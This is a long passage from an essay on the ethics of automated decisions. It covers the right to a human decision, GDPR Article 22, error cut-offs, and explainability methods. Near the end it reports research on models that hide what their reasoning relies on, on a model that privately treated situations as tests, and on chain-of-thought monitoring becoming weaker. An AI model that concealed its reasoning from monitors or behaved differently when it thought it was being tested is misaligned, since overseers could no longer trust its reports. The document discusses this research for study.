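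Tasioulas adds that some choices have several reasonable answers and no single best one. A judge deciding on bail has to consider the risk that the accused will flee or reoffend, the seriousness of the charge and the effect of detention on any dependants. Two judges could weigh these differently without either being mistaken. Replacing judges with an algorithm would make decisions more consistent, which also matters, but someone would have to choose a single weighting for everyone.

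Susienka's further complaint about accuracy is that AI systems assess people using statistics about others. She thinks a patient deserves more than "a report about people like me". But doctors also rely on how earlier patients fared, and Huq points out that a machine could use detailed evidence about the individual.

He does think that statistical evidence is weaker for some purposes, and adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The laptop's owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because of the odds, while a friend believes it because she is looking at it. If the screen is not blue, the owner was unlucky, but the friend's mistake needs explaining because her belief depended on what was on the screen.

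An insurer that accuses a patient of fraud should therefore have evidence about what she did, not just figures showing that people like her often cheat. Predicting whether a treatment will help her is different because any forecast has to draw on other cases, whoever makes it.

If the patient has a right to a human decision, she can presumably give it up. Susienka does not want to stop people from having an AI judge if they prefer one, for example because human courts have treated them unfairly. This fits her argument about what defendants and patients are owed, but it is harder to reconcile with her argument about the decision-maker's dignity and a healthy democracy, since one patient cannot give those up on everyone else's behalf.

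### How widely people share the view

*Against Moral Deference* (2026) quotes the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, who ask whether there would be "any residual discomfort" if AI decisions became fairer than typical human ones. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported some evidence on this in 2018. In nine studies, people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. The dislike persisted when the decisions turned out well, and was linked to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. Limiting machines to giving advice made them more acceptable.

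Those studies predate modern language models, and newer findings are mixed. In 2025 Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people still trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with the AI in future more often than with a human adviser. But in another 2025 study, which Gray co-wrote, Americans rated a language model's moral advice slightly higher than that of *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* advice column. People may be growing more open to AI as an adviser, but that does not mean they would accept it as a judge.

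It is also unclear how far this aversion reflects Susienka's concern. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but the gap shrank when the AI judge gave people a hearing and reasons they could understand. *The Ethical Case for Algorithmic Adjudication*, a set of teaching slides, attributes the preference in this line of work to "hard factors", by which the researchers meant beliefs about how accurate and thorough the judge would be. These beliefs mattered more than ideas about human dignity. If that is right, much of the discomfort might disappear as AI judges proved accurate and thorough.

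Public discomfort can also lead to worse results. Huq describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people make the decisions, and it found defective pipes at a much lower rate. Susienka's argument doesn't support that choice, because recognition respect is not owed to water pipes.

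### A right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones. She names Tasioulas and Huq as supporters of this right, but Huq argues against it in his article. Tasioulas has since defended a qualified version, which would keep AI from making certain decisions and let people opt out of or appeal others.

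Huq points out that no machine makes a decision entirely on its own, because people choose the system's design and training data. A right to a human decision must therefore mean a right to human judgment after the system has classified someone. He then asks why the timing should matter.

The most obvious reason to have a person decide is that a person might catch a mistake. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when a conscientious employee looked into it.

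Huq thinks such cases mislead us about the effects of a general right. The people who appeal may be those with the most money or education, and some people the system rightly refused will persuade a reviewer to reverse the decision. When that happens, someone in greater need may lose out. He would rather correct the records and the system, which would help everyone affected, including those who never appeal. He suggests replacing the right to a human decision with "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision".

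This seriously challenges anyone who wants human decisions because they expect those decisions to be better. It does not refute Susienka's argument, which assumes that the machine is already right. Huq responds to that kind of argument by saying that the demand for a human may be little more than "an aesthetic preference", and that what strikes us as dehumanising may seem mundane to our children. They might well get used to it, but that would not make it acceptable, since people have got used to many kinds of bad treatment.

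Huq's argument is also narrower than this exchange suggests. He is writing about governments, and says that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component. A person would therefore still judge how much benefit justifies what is given up for it. But Huq's reason is that machines are not capable of making such decisions, so unlike Susienka's reason, it could stop applying if they became capable.

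Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most strongly on human involvement where the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. Susienka can explain the pattern, because a person who faces prison or death has the strongest claim to recognition. But these are also the cases where insisting on a less accurate human does the most harm, because mistakes are most damaging there.

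### What the law requires

Many governments have endorsed some version of the right, at least in their guidelines. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among them. In these versions, a person with final authority can review important decisions made by AI. American courts have moved in a similar direction. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that an algorithm's risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community.

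The best-known legal provision is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*). The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, except those that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

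Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it seemed that a company could avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the system produced. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a European insurer could not avoid Article 22 merely by having someone else send the letter.

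Lawmakers have since moved towards allowing more automation. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the country's version of the rule, while keeping tighter limits for sensitive information such as health records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 so that companies could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Under both texts, people can still ask for human intervention. That may help a patient get a mistake corrected, but a person considers her case only after the refusal, and only if she asks.

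## The view that technical fixes contain ethical choices

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, but someone would still have to decide which mistakes the machine should avoid. Some critics think most technical fixes contain choices like this. If so, engineers repairing a system will settle some of the ethical concerns before they can hand them over to anyone else, perhaps without anybody noticing.

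### Which claims to refuse

Suppose the insurer's system estimates how likely each claim is to fall outside the policy, and the insurer refuses every claim whose estimate is above a cut-off. Of 1,000 claims, 100 actually fall outside the policy. The insurer is considering two cut-offs.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims refused | 150 | 300 |
| Valid claims refused | 90 | 220 |
| Invalid claims paid | 40 | 20 |
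| Accuracy | 87% | 76% |
| Cost if a needless payment is ten times worse than a wrongful refusal | 490 | 420 |
| Cost if a wrongful refusal is ten times worse than a needless payment | 940 | 2,220 |

Setting A makes 130 mistakes and setting B makes 240, but the insurer might still prefer B. Moving from A to B means refusing another 130 valid claims to avoid 20 needless payments, which is worthwhile if the insurer considers a needless payment more than 6.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A patient would probably consider a wrongful refusal worse, since it may leave her without the treatment, while a needless payment costs the insurer money.

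The model is the same in both settings, so the insurer cannot choose between them based on the model's quality. Choosing the more accurate setting still involves a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is, because accuracy gives both kinds equal weight.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give the general rule for such cases. If a claim has probability *p* of falling outside the policy, the expected cost of refusing it is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a wrongful refusal, and the expected cost of paying it is *p* times the cost of a needless payment. The insurer should therefore refuse when *p* is greater than the cost of a wrongful refusal divided by the sum of the two costs. If a wrongful refusal costs 1 and a needless payment costs 10, that threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so this insurer should refuse a claim even if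 it is 90% likely to be valid. With the costs reversed, it should pay unless it is at least 91% sure that the claim is invalid. Without stated costs, the probability alone justifies neither paying nor refusing.

Philosophers of science call this problem "inductive risk". *Gatekeeping* (2026), a paper on the history of cold fusion, quotes Heather Douglas's comparison of emergency rooms with courts. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Both policies are reasonable, and better statistics would not show that either institution should copy the other.

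An average error rate can also hide higher rates for some patients. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) tested AI systems that watch surgical video and confirm that the surgeon has a clear enough view to proceed safely. The systems' overall rate of false confirmations was about 10%, as intended, but it was 17–21% on videos that experts disagreed about. A stricter rule could protect those disputed cases, but for one system it cut the share of adequate views confirmed in time from 33% to 11%. Someone has to decide whether the extra protection justifies that loss.

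A better model would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, and a perfect one would remove the need to choose a cut-off. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a valid claim, because training or testing the system requires past claims labelled as valid or invalid. Deciding whether a treatment was "medically necessary" is partly a value judgment, and even a perfect system would reproduce the judgments in its labels.

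Fixing the other failures involves similar choices. Engineers who limit how much a system can reveal about any one person have to choose the limit, and those who make a model output "I don't know" when its confidence is low have to choose the cutoff.

### Five traps

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that engineers overlook these choices because of a habit that usually serves computer scientists well, which is to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it. This habit lets them use the same code to sort loan applications and job applications. But Selbst and colleagues think fairness is a property of whole institutions, such as courts and workplaces, so calling a piece of software fair by itself is an "abstraction error". They describe five traps that follow from this error.

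Engineers fall into the framing trap when they leave out a relevant part of the system. The designers of a risk score for bail hearings might guarantee that it keeps racial disparities below a certain level. If judges follow the score only sometimes, or overrule it more often for one group, the guarantee no longer holds.

The portability trap is reusing a tool in a setting where its assumptions are wrong. A program that screens job applications can let weak candidates through, because interviewers will reject them later. A program used in court that wrongly labels someone high-risk may keep that person in jail.

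The formalism trap is treating a formula as the whole meaning of a word like "fairness". Journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, had different error rates for different groups. The company that made it replied that the score was equally accurate across groups. Mathematicians can prove that two definitions of fairness conflict, but not which one a court should use. Fairness can also depend on the reason for a decision, not just its outcome. For example, an American employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, even if he could legally have fired her for another reason.

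New tools also change the people who use them. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to account for this the "ripple effect trap." A judge who sees a dangerousness score at every sentencing may start to give less weight to rehabilitation, which has no score.

The solutionism trap is the failure to ask whether a tool should be built at all. A court that wants fairer bail decisions could release people charged with nonviolent offences without scoring their risk. An insurer could stop requiring advance approval for treatments it almost always approves, and would then need no system to process those requests.

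These arguments are illustrated with examples, but they do not show how often engineers fall into the traps. They concern fairness, although the framing trap applies equally to explanations. An accurate explanation of a refusal does not help the patient if the insurer's staff never pass it on. Selbst and colleagues want engineers to keep using formulas, but recommend checking for the traps in reverse order, starting with whether a technical solution is appropriate at all.

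### Whose problem the fix solves

Weinberg admitted that technological fixes do not address deeper causes. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov has a different objection, to what he calls "solutionism". In an excerpt from his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, published by the magazine Policy Options, he argues that enthusiasts for technology assume they know what the problem is before they have investigated it. One of his examples is online courses in which students grade each other's work. These courses may pass on facts well, but he thinks education is mainly training in how to think, which takes time with a teacher. He expects colleges short of money to choose the cheap online courses anyway and to lose interest in harder reforms.

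An insurer might define its problem as slow processing, while patients think the problem is that the policy covers too little. A faster system would solve only the insurer's problem. De Cremer and Narayanan (2023), in *How AI tools can—and cannot—help organizations become more ethical*, describe a related temptation for managers, who come to think that removing bias from a tool is easier than retraining the people who behave badly.

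Morozov also thinks that inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity can be virtues even though they look like flaws. Vague wording in a policy might let a sympathetic reviewer approve an unusual treatment, but it also lets an unsympathetic reviewer refuse an ordinary one, so it is hard to say in advance whether patients would be worse off with clearer wording.

In his *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff argues that AI ethics should start from power, by asking who benefits from a system, who gains power through it, whose voice counts and which business model is behind it. He says that researchers who look for biases without asking these questions are providing "bug-fixing services to the industry". He thinks they should ask whether a political community wants companies to use the technology in this way at all.

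The two cut-offs show why it matters who has the power to choose between them. The insurer decides how much weight to give a wrongful refusal, although the patient suffers it. An ethicist who checked only whether the system applied the chosen cut-off correctly would miss this.

Mühlhoff's approach is better at raising such questions than at answering them. He recommends seeing AI as a network of machines, companies and users, and says he favours this perspective because it makes criticism possible, not because it is truer. To establish that a particular insurer is abusing its power, someone would still have to examine its refusals and who gained from them.

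### Choices that nobody notices

Other writers locate the ethical choices in how people delegate work to machines. Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, compares AI systems with artificial guardians in old stories, such as Talos in Greek myth, who had a single fatal weak point, and the Golem in Jewish folklore, which people could deactivate. Radanliev thinks that in both the stories and modern AI, people give an artificial agent limited authority to act for them, and things go wrong because they specified its goals badly or failed to supervise it.

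Radanliev extends this argument to opacity, claiming that gaps in understanding are built in when different organisations design, train and use a system and nobody has to keep track of the whole. This could well explain why nobody at the insurer can account for the refusal. It is less convincing as a general explanation, because a neural network can be opaque even to someone who built, trained and used it alone. The myths show that the worry is old, but they are not evidence about what causes failures today.

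His proposals are more practical. People who delegate authority to an advanced AI system should limit what it can do and be able to audit it, interrupt it and, where feasible, reverse its release. Developers should report large training runs. Much of this requires engineering. For example, an insurer cannot trace a refusal without reliable records of what the system received and produced. Good governance therefore depends on technical work, which itself depends on ethical choices.

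The choices can be very small. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, reviewed 33 philosophy papers on AI agents and drew out their implications for programmers who use such agents to write code. The title refers to dividing software into parts that each handle one matter, and Cheong and colleagues argue that ethics cannot be one of those parts. An agent that adds a feature may also settle how long to keep users' data, whether to record personal details in a log and whether the feature works with a blind person's screen reader. If a programmer approves the code without noticing these choices, perhaps nobody made them deliberately.

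For example, an insurer might ask an agent to build a page where patients upload evidence for an appeal. The agent might set the page to keep every file for ten years. The page would work and leak nothing, but patients might object if they knew.

Cheong and colleagues suggest that teams list the kinds of choice an agent must refer to a person, and have the agent report every choice its instructions left open. They also recommend keeping changes small enough for someone to read, because a person can approve code without controlling it. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has tested them with programming teams, and some of the supporting papers are about quite different systems, such as chatbots that negotiate.

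### Bringing the choices into the open

A critic of this view can accept that fixes contain ethical choices and reply that engineering helps people see them. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) points out that a social worker can promise to act in "the best interests of the child" without saying what those are. A program's designers have to specify what it should predict and how much risk counts as high, so other people can dispute those choices. Many bail tools, for instance, predict whether someone will miss a court date, which may happen because they lack transport, while the legal question is whether they will flee or hurt someone.

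The insurer's clerks already trade wrongful refusals against needless payments, but nobody has written down the rate. Software could require the insurer to state one. Yamin and colleagues trained small language models on cases that left out how much weight to give one or both mistakes. The models learned to identify what was missing and withhold a decision, but they could not work out what the weight should be, which is what people disagree about.

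Stating a number has its own dangers. If an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of another, American regulators treat the gap as strong evidence of discrimination. Abebe and colleagues report that some employers came to treat 80% as a target and neglected other kinds of discrimination.

Critics can also reply that every technology involves value judgments. Bridge designers must decide how much extra safety is worth paying for, yet engineers can still repair bridges. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that AI ethicists treat too many developments as pressing moral problems, partly because people evolved to suspect wrongdoing quickly. This is a fair warning against treating every default setting as a moral crisis. But bridge designers usually have to follow public safety standards, whereas the insurer in the example sets its own cut-off and the patients never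 see it.

A fix that contains an ethical choice may still work. Sætra and Selinger (2024), in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, object to critics who use "techno-fix" as an insult and assume that all such fixes will fail. Past failures don't prove that the next attempt will fail, and people with different values may judge the same result differently. Remedies that don't use technology have drawbacks too. An old example of a techno-fix is to enclose open streetcars so that passengers can't jump onto them or fall off, instead of relying on bans and fines.

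The invented guideline in the patient's letter is a similar case. Ensuring that every citation is real helps both the insurer and the patient. Mühlhoff may be right that the industry should do this work itself, but that complaint is about who makes the repair. Hardly anyone would dispute the standard for whether a guideline exists, so engineers can fix this fault before most other questions are settled.

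Wrongly separating technical fixes from ethical choices matters most when the people affected want different things from the fix. A cut-off that suits an insurer can harm its patients, and greater accuracy does not settle whose interests should come first. Imagining a perfect system is still useful, provided one defines "perfect".

If the insurer published its ratio of ten to one, patients could object before it refused their claims. They would still need a regulator, court or other body with the power to make the insurer change the ratio.

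## Opacity: what can be explained, and what people are owed

Publishing the ratio would show patients how the insurer weighs its mistakes, but not why the system put a particular patient's claim above the cut-off. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016. A company may keep its system secret, the people affected may lack the training to read code, or the system may compute in a way so unlike human reasoning that even experts with full access cannot follow it.

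These problems need different remedies. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and a patients' group can hire an expert. Neither step helps if nobody can follow the computation. An insurer might find it convenient to blur the difference by calling its AI a black box instead of admitting that it never checked which records it gave the system.

### Why nobody can follow the computation

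The owner of a neural network can inspect every number in it. Buijsman argues that this does not explain an output, because there are too many operations for anyone to survey and each one is hard to interpret by itself.

A language model with 32 billion adjustable numbers, which is not especially large, performs roughly one multiplication per number for each short piece of text it processes. Someone checking one multiplication a second, without stopping, would need about a thousand years to check all the multiplications for one piece.

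The other problem, which more time would not solve, is that the individual steps of a neural network can't be read as reasons for a decision. A line in an ordinary program might tell the computer to refuse a loan if the applicant's debts exceed a certain sum. A step in a neural network multiplies one number by another and adds the result to a total, with no reference to debt, and that total then feeds into thousands of others.

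People therefore tend to discover mistakes by testing or using a system. Buijsman's example is Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. The mistake is easy to understand afterwards, because the moon has the right shape and colour, but hardly anyone would have predicted it from the numbers.

### Models simple enough to read

One solution is to use a model that people can read from start to finish. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) gives the example of a lender that approves anyone who earns more than 5,000 euros a month, or more than 3,000 if they have no debt, and rejects everyone else.

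An applicant who earns 4,000 euros and owes money can read the lender's rule and work out exactly why it rejected her. She can also see a flaw in the rule, which treats an unpaid phone bill like a large gambling debt. No separate explanation could be more accurate, because the lender used this rule to make the decision.

A realistic model would have many more rules, and a person could struggle to follow a few thousand of them. Simple models are also of little use to an insurer whose system reads doctors' letters. Engineers have developed other methods for such systems. Most of these methods leave the opaque model in place and try to explain it from outside.

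### Scoring each fact

Feature attribution gives each fact in a case a score for how much it moved the result. The best-known version uses the Shapley value, which mathematicians devised to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted it to explain AI systems.

Suppose the insurer refuses any claim that its system rates as more than 55% likely to fall outside the policy. The patient has a rare diagnosis and wants a new treatment, and the system rates her claim at 90%. The table shows how two different systems would rate her claim and those of three other patients whose files are otherwise the same.

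| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common diagnosis, older treatment | 20% | 20% |
| Rare diagnosis, older treatment | 30% | 50% |
| Common diagnosis, new treatment | 40% | 60% |
| Rare diagnosis, new treatment | 90% | 90% |
| Shapley value of the diagnosis | 30 points | 30 points |
| Shapley value of the treatment | 40 points | 40 points |

The calculation for System 1 starts from the figure for the common diagnosis and the older treatment, which is 20%. Changing the diagnosis first adds 10 points, and then changing the treatment adds 60. In the opposite order, the treatment adds 20 points and the diagnosis adds 50. A fact's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the possible orders, so the diagnosis gets (10 + 50) / 2 = 30 points and the treatment gets (60 + 20) / 2 = 40. Together they account for the 70 points between the starting 20% and the patient's 90%.

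Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only way to assign scores that add up and have three attractive properties. The scores, added to the starting figure, equal the system's output. A fact missing from the case gets a score of zero. If engineers change the system so that a fact contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other facts are, the fact's score does not fall.

A patient may need to know whether correcting an error in her file would change an insurer's decision, and these properties do not guarantee that she can learn this from Shapley values. Systems 1 and 2 give her identical Shapley values, but in System 1 most of the increase in her percentage comes from the combination of a rare diagnosis and a new treatment, while in System 2 each fact adds to it separately. Suppose a clerk entered the wrong diagnosis, and hers is actually common. Correcting the file would lower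 her percentage to 40% in System 1, and the insurer would pay. In System 2 it would fall only to 60%, and the insurer would still refuse.

The calculation also becomes unmanageable with more facts. Twenty facts have over a million combinations, so the tools estimate the scores from a sample. When they leave out a fact, they often fill it in as if it were independent of the others, so they may test the system on patients who could not exist, such as a newborn with a history of smoking.

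Even trained people can struggle with Shapley-based explanations. Robbins cites a 2024 study of people with advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning. Those who saw the explanations found them confusing and classified cases no better than those who did not.

A more basic worry is that an explanation can look convincing when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the huge number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that feature attribution and several other methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of neural networks that have learned nothing,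 because their weights are still random.

"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" recommends treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against rival explanations of what the network is doing. An insurer that sends patients attribution scores without such tests cannot rule out that the scores are artifacts of the method and don't reflect how the network reached its decision.

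### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the system to reach another result. The rejected borrower would have got her loan with no debt, or with an income above 5,000 euros a month. The patient might learn that the insurer would have approved her treatment if her record had shown six weeks of physiotherapy. If she did the physiotherapy but her doctor forgot to record it, she would know to send evidence of it.

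This kind of explanation is much easier to check than a score. An auditor can change the one fact, rerun the system and see whether the result changes, without understanding anything about the computation.

But there are usually many changes that would have worked, and the company chooses which to mention. It could tell the borrower to earn another thousand euros a month when paying off a small debt would have been enough. If the company replaces the model before she follows the advice, the advice may also be out of date.

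A counterfactual also does not justify the rule. Buijsman points out that someone can accept all the facts behind a decision and still dispute the reasoning. The patient may think it absurd to require physiotherapy for her condition, and she needs to know the purpose of the requirement to argue this properly.

Buijsman also reviews experiments in which people saw attribution scores or counterfactuals alongside a system's outputs. These explanations generally did not help people predict what the system would do in new cases, which is one of the usual signs of understanding. This seems to be a fault of current explanations rather than evidence that understanding is useless.

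### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study a network's computation by recording its internal activity while it processes many texts. They look for patterns in this activity, called features, that each respond to one recognisable thing. They then strengthen or suppress a feature to see whether the output changes as expected. They can also follow how features affect one another to trace a circuit, the series of internal steps behind a particular output.

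In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a feature for Texas that led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is better evidence than a plausible story because changing the supposed cause changed the answer.

When a model processes a forty-page medical record and refuses a claim, the reason is much harder to trace. Buijsman notes that changing a network's internal parts also sometimes has unintended effects, because the parts interact in so many ways.

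Researchers disagree about how tangled these networks are. Many have thought that a single neuron, one of the network's basic units, usually responds to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron, from a network that classified pictures, seemed to detect both cats' faces and the front ends of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that this view was largely a mistake caused by poor tools and flaws in early networks. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable. He now estimates that in one modern open model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main function and only 2–4% are not yet understood.

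These figures are preliminary, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, praises the work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to their unpublished designs. If Cammarata is right, Buijsman's second reason for opacity is much weaker than it seemed. The first would remain, because a list of what a million neurons respond to does not show which of them mattered to one refusal.

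Two leading interpretability teams have meanwhile become less ambitious. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where they could measure progress. Anthropic's team followed, as Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, Lindsey says, but now prioritises research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey adds that the company increasingly needs to find out why models misbehave, and that reading their outputs and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to do so.

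Anthropic has had more success translating a network's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two language models. One turns a snapshot of the activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a description in words. The other reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

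During pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions indicated that the model was treating some situations as tests without writing that it was. The researchers used other methods to confirm this finding.

This partly answers one of Robbins's objections. He compares explaining a network to translating from German for someone who knows no German and so cannot judge the translation. But that person could ask a second translator to turn the English back into German, and compare the result with the original. A close match would be reassuring but not conclusive, because translators who work together could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable.

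Anthropic already monitors its models with tools of this kind, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They are also far from producing an explanation that an insurer could send to a patient. An insurer that rents a model over the internet normally cannot see its internal activity, and the companies that can see it mostly look for dangerous behaviour rather than the reasons a claim was refused.

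### The model's own written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is the easiest explanation to obtain and looks the most like a human one. But it is hard to know whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the answer.

Researchers can test this by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it in its reasoning. In a 2025 experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

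An insurer or a regulator could run a similar test on refusals by submitting the same medical record twice and changing only the price of the treatment. If the system approves the treatment at the lower price but refuses it at the higher one, citing only clinical reasons, those reasons are at best incomplete.

Those two models are now old. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a more recent study, found that the written reasoning of leading models generally reveals what they are doing, though not always. Longer reasoning tended to reveal more, and monitoring the reasoning worked better than monitoring only the models' actions. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring written reasoning for safety but warn that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. Their warning looks justified, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across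 the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent, partly because they can do more without writing it down.

Training may counteract some of this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carried more information about their final output. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing. The reasoning improved in every case and also became more consistent with the output.

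An explanation that is consistent with a model's outputs helps people predict what the model will do, but it may not be faithful to how the model produced them. Similarly, a press officer's statement can fit a company's decision perfectly and still leave out why the directors made it.

### What an explanation is for

How good an explanation has to be depends on what the patient needs it for. An explanation might help investigators work out who should answer for a mistake, or help staff notice one, but some philosophers think people are owed explanations for their own use.

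Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to "informed self-advocacy". As Buijsman summarises it, they must be able to present their interests, navigate a system of rules to achieve their goals, and hold someone to account for mistakes or unfairness. A patient who does not know why the insurer refused her can only resend the same documents. If she learns that the system overlooked her failed treatment with an older drug, she can point to the page that records it.

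Explanations might well benefit articulate patients most, just as Huq says appeals mostly help people who are good at arguing. But withholding explanations wouldn't remove their advantage, because they would also be the most likely to hire a lawyer or find a sympathetic official. A clear explanation at least reduces how much skill an appeal requires.

Insurers also object that doctors who know the rules will learn to write whatever gets a claim approved. This is a real problem if doctors write false statements. But if rewording the same facts gets a claim approved, the system's decisions depended on wording, and it would have been rejecting claims from honest patients whose doctors used the wrong phrase.

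Bram Vaassen, also writing in 2022, argues that opaque decisions make it harder for people to plan their lives around their own goals and preferences. A patient choosing between two insurance policies, or deciding whether to take a job in another state, needs to know in advance how each insurer would treat her condition, so even a perfect explanation after a refusal would come too late to help her decide.

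Robbins sets aside general explanations of how a model works, because someone who has to judge a particular output needs to know what produced that output. Vaassen's argument suggests general explanations deserve more attention, since people can only plan around a rule they know beforehand. People also need the rule to stay the same for a while. An insurer that replaced its model every month could explain each refusal accurately and still leave its customers unable to plan.

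Seth Lazar (2024) argues that AI systems create new power over people and intensify existing power, and that those who hold it must be able to show that they are using it legitimately. In a democracy, this requirement protects individual liberty, equality between people and their ability to govern themselves together. He holds that good results are not enough, because people can be subject to someone's unaccountable power even while it serves them well.

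On this argument, explaining each refusal privately to the patient might not be enough. A thousand patients could each receive a reasonable letter without anyone discovering that the insurer had stopped paying for a whole class of treatments. The public, or a regulator acting for it, would need to know the general policy and who set it.

Much of that information does not depend on understanding the network. Buijsman discusses proposals for organisations to publish what a system is for, how they turned that purpose into a technical target, how well it performs and which groups it treats worse. He thinks these disclosures would let people challenge the system as a whole, but not the reasoning in an individual case. That reasoning can be mistaken even if the system is acceptable overall.

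### Whether added explanations help at all

Robbins agrees that opacity can be an ethical problem, but he denies that explanations added to an opaque system have any ethical value. His argument depends on whether someone can check the output independently.

If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can order a biopsy. Robbins thinks the biopsy gives the doctor all the control she needs, and that learning which edge of the mole led to the classification would add nothing. The explanation might still interest researchers, because an unexpected feature could suggest a new hypothesis about skin cancer.

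No test comparable to a biopsy can establish who is the best candidate for a job, because people disagree about what makes a candidate good, so the process of choosing must itself be judged. The same is partly true of deciding whether a treatment is "medically necessary." Robbins compares an explanation added afterward to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, using only the applications and the result, without speaking to its members.

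He also doubts that explanations can expose discrimination. A system that never receives anyone's race can use facts closely related to it, such as names and addresses, or some combination that nobody would recognise. So an explanation that showed no suspicious facts would not prove that the system was fair.

That is right, but the explanation can still have ethical value. A smoke alarm that misses some fires is still worth having, provided people don't treat its silence as proof that there is no fire. If a well-tested explanation shows that a patient's postcode counted heavily against her, she has learned something important, even though one that revealed no such problem would have proved little. The comparison with the outside committee also applies less to counterfactuals, because an auditor can check them by rerunning the system.

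Robbins makes a stronger case when he recommends avoiding opaque models wherever people need to understand the decision. Buijsman suggests a less drastic solution. People need the decision explained, and an organisation can often arrange its work so that a person makes the decision for reasons she can state, while an opaque system assists her. For instance, the insurer's system could find the relevant pages in a long medical record, and a doctor could read them and decide.

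### The legal right to an explanation

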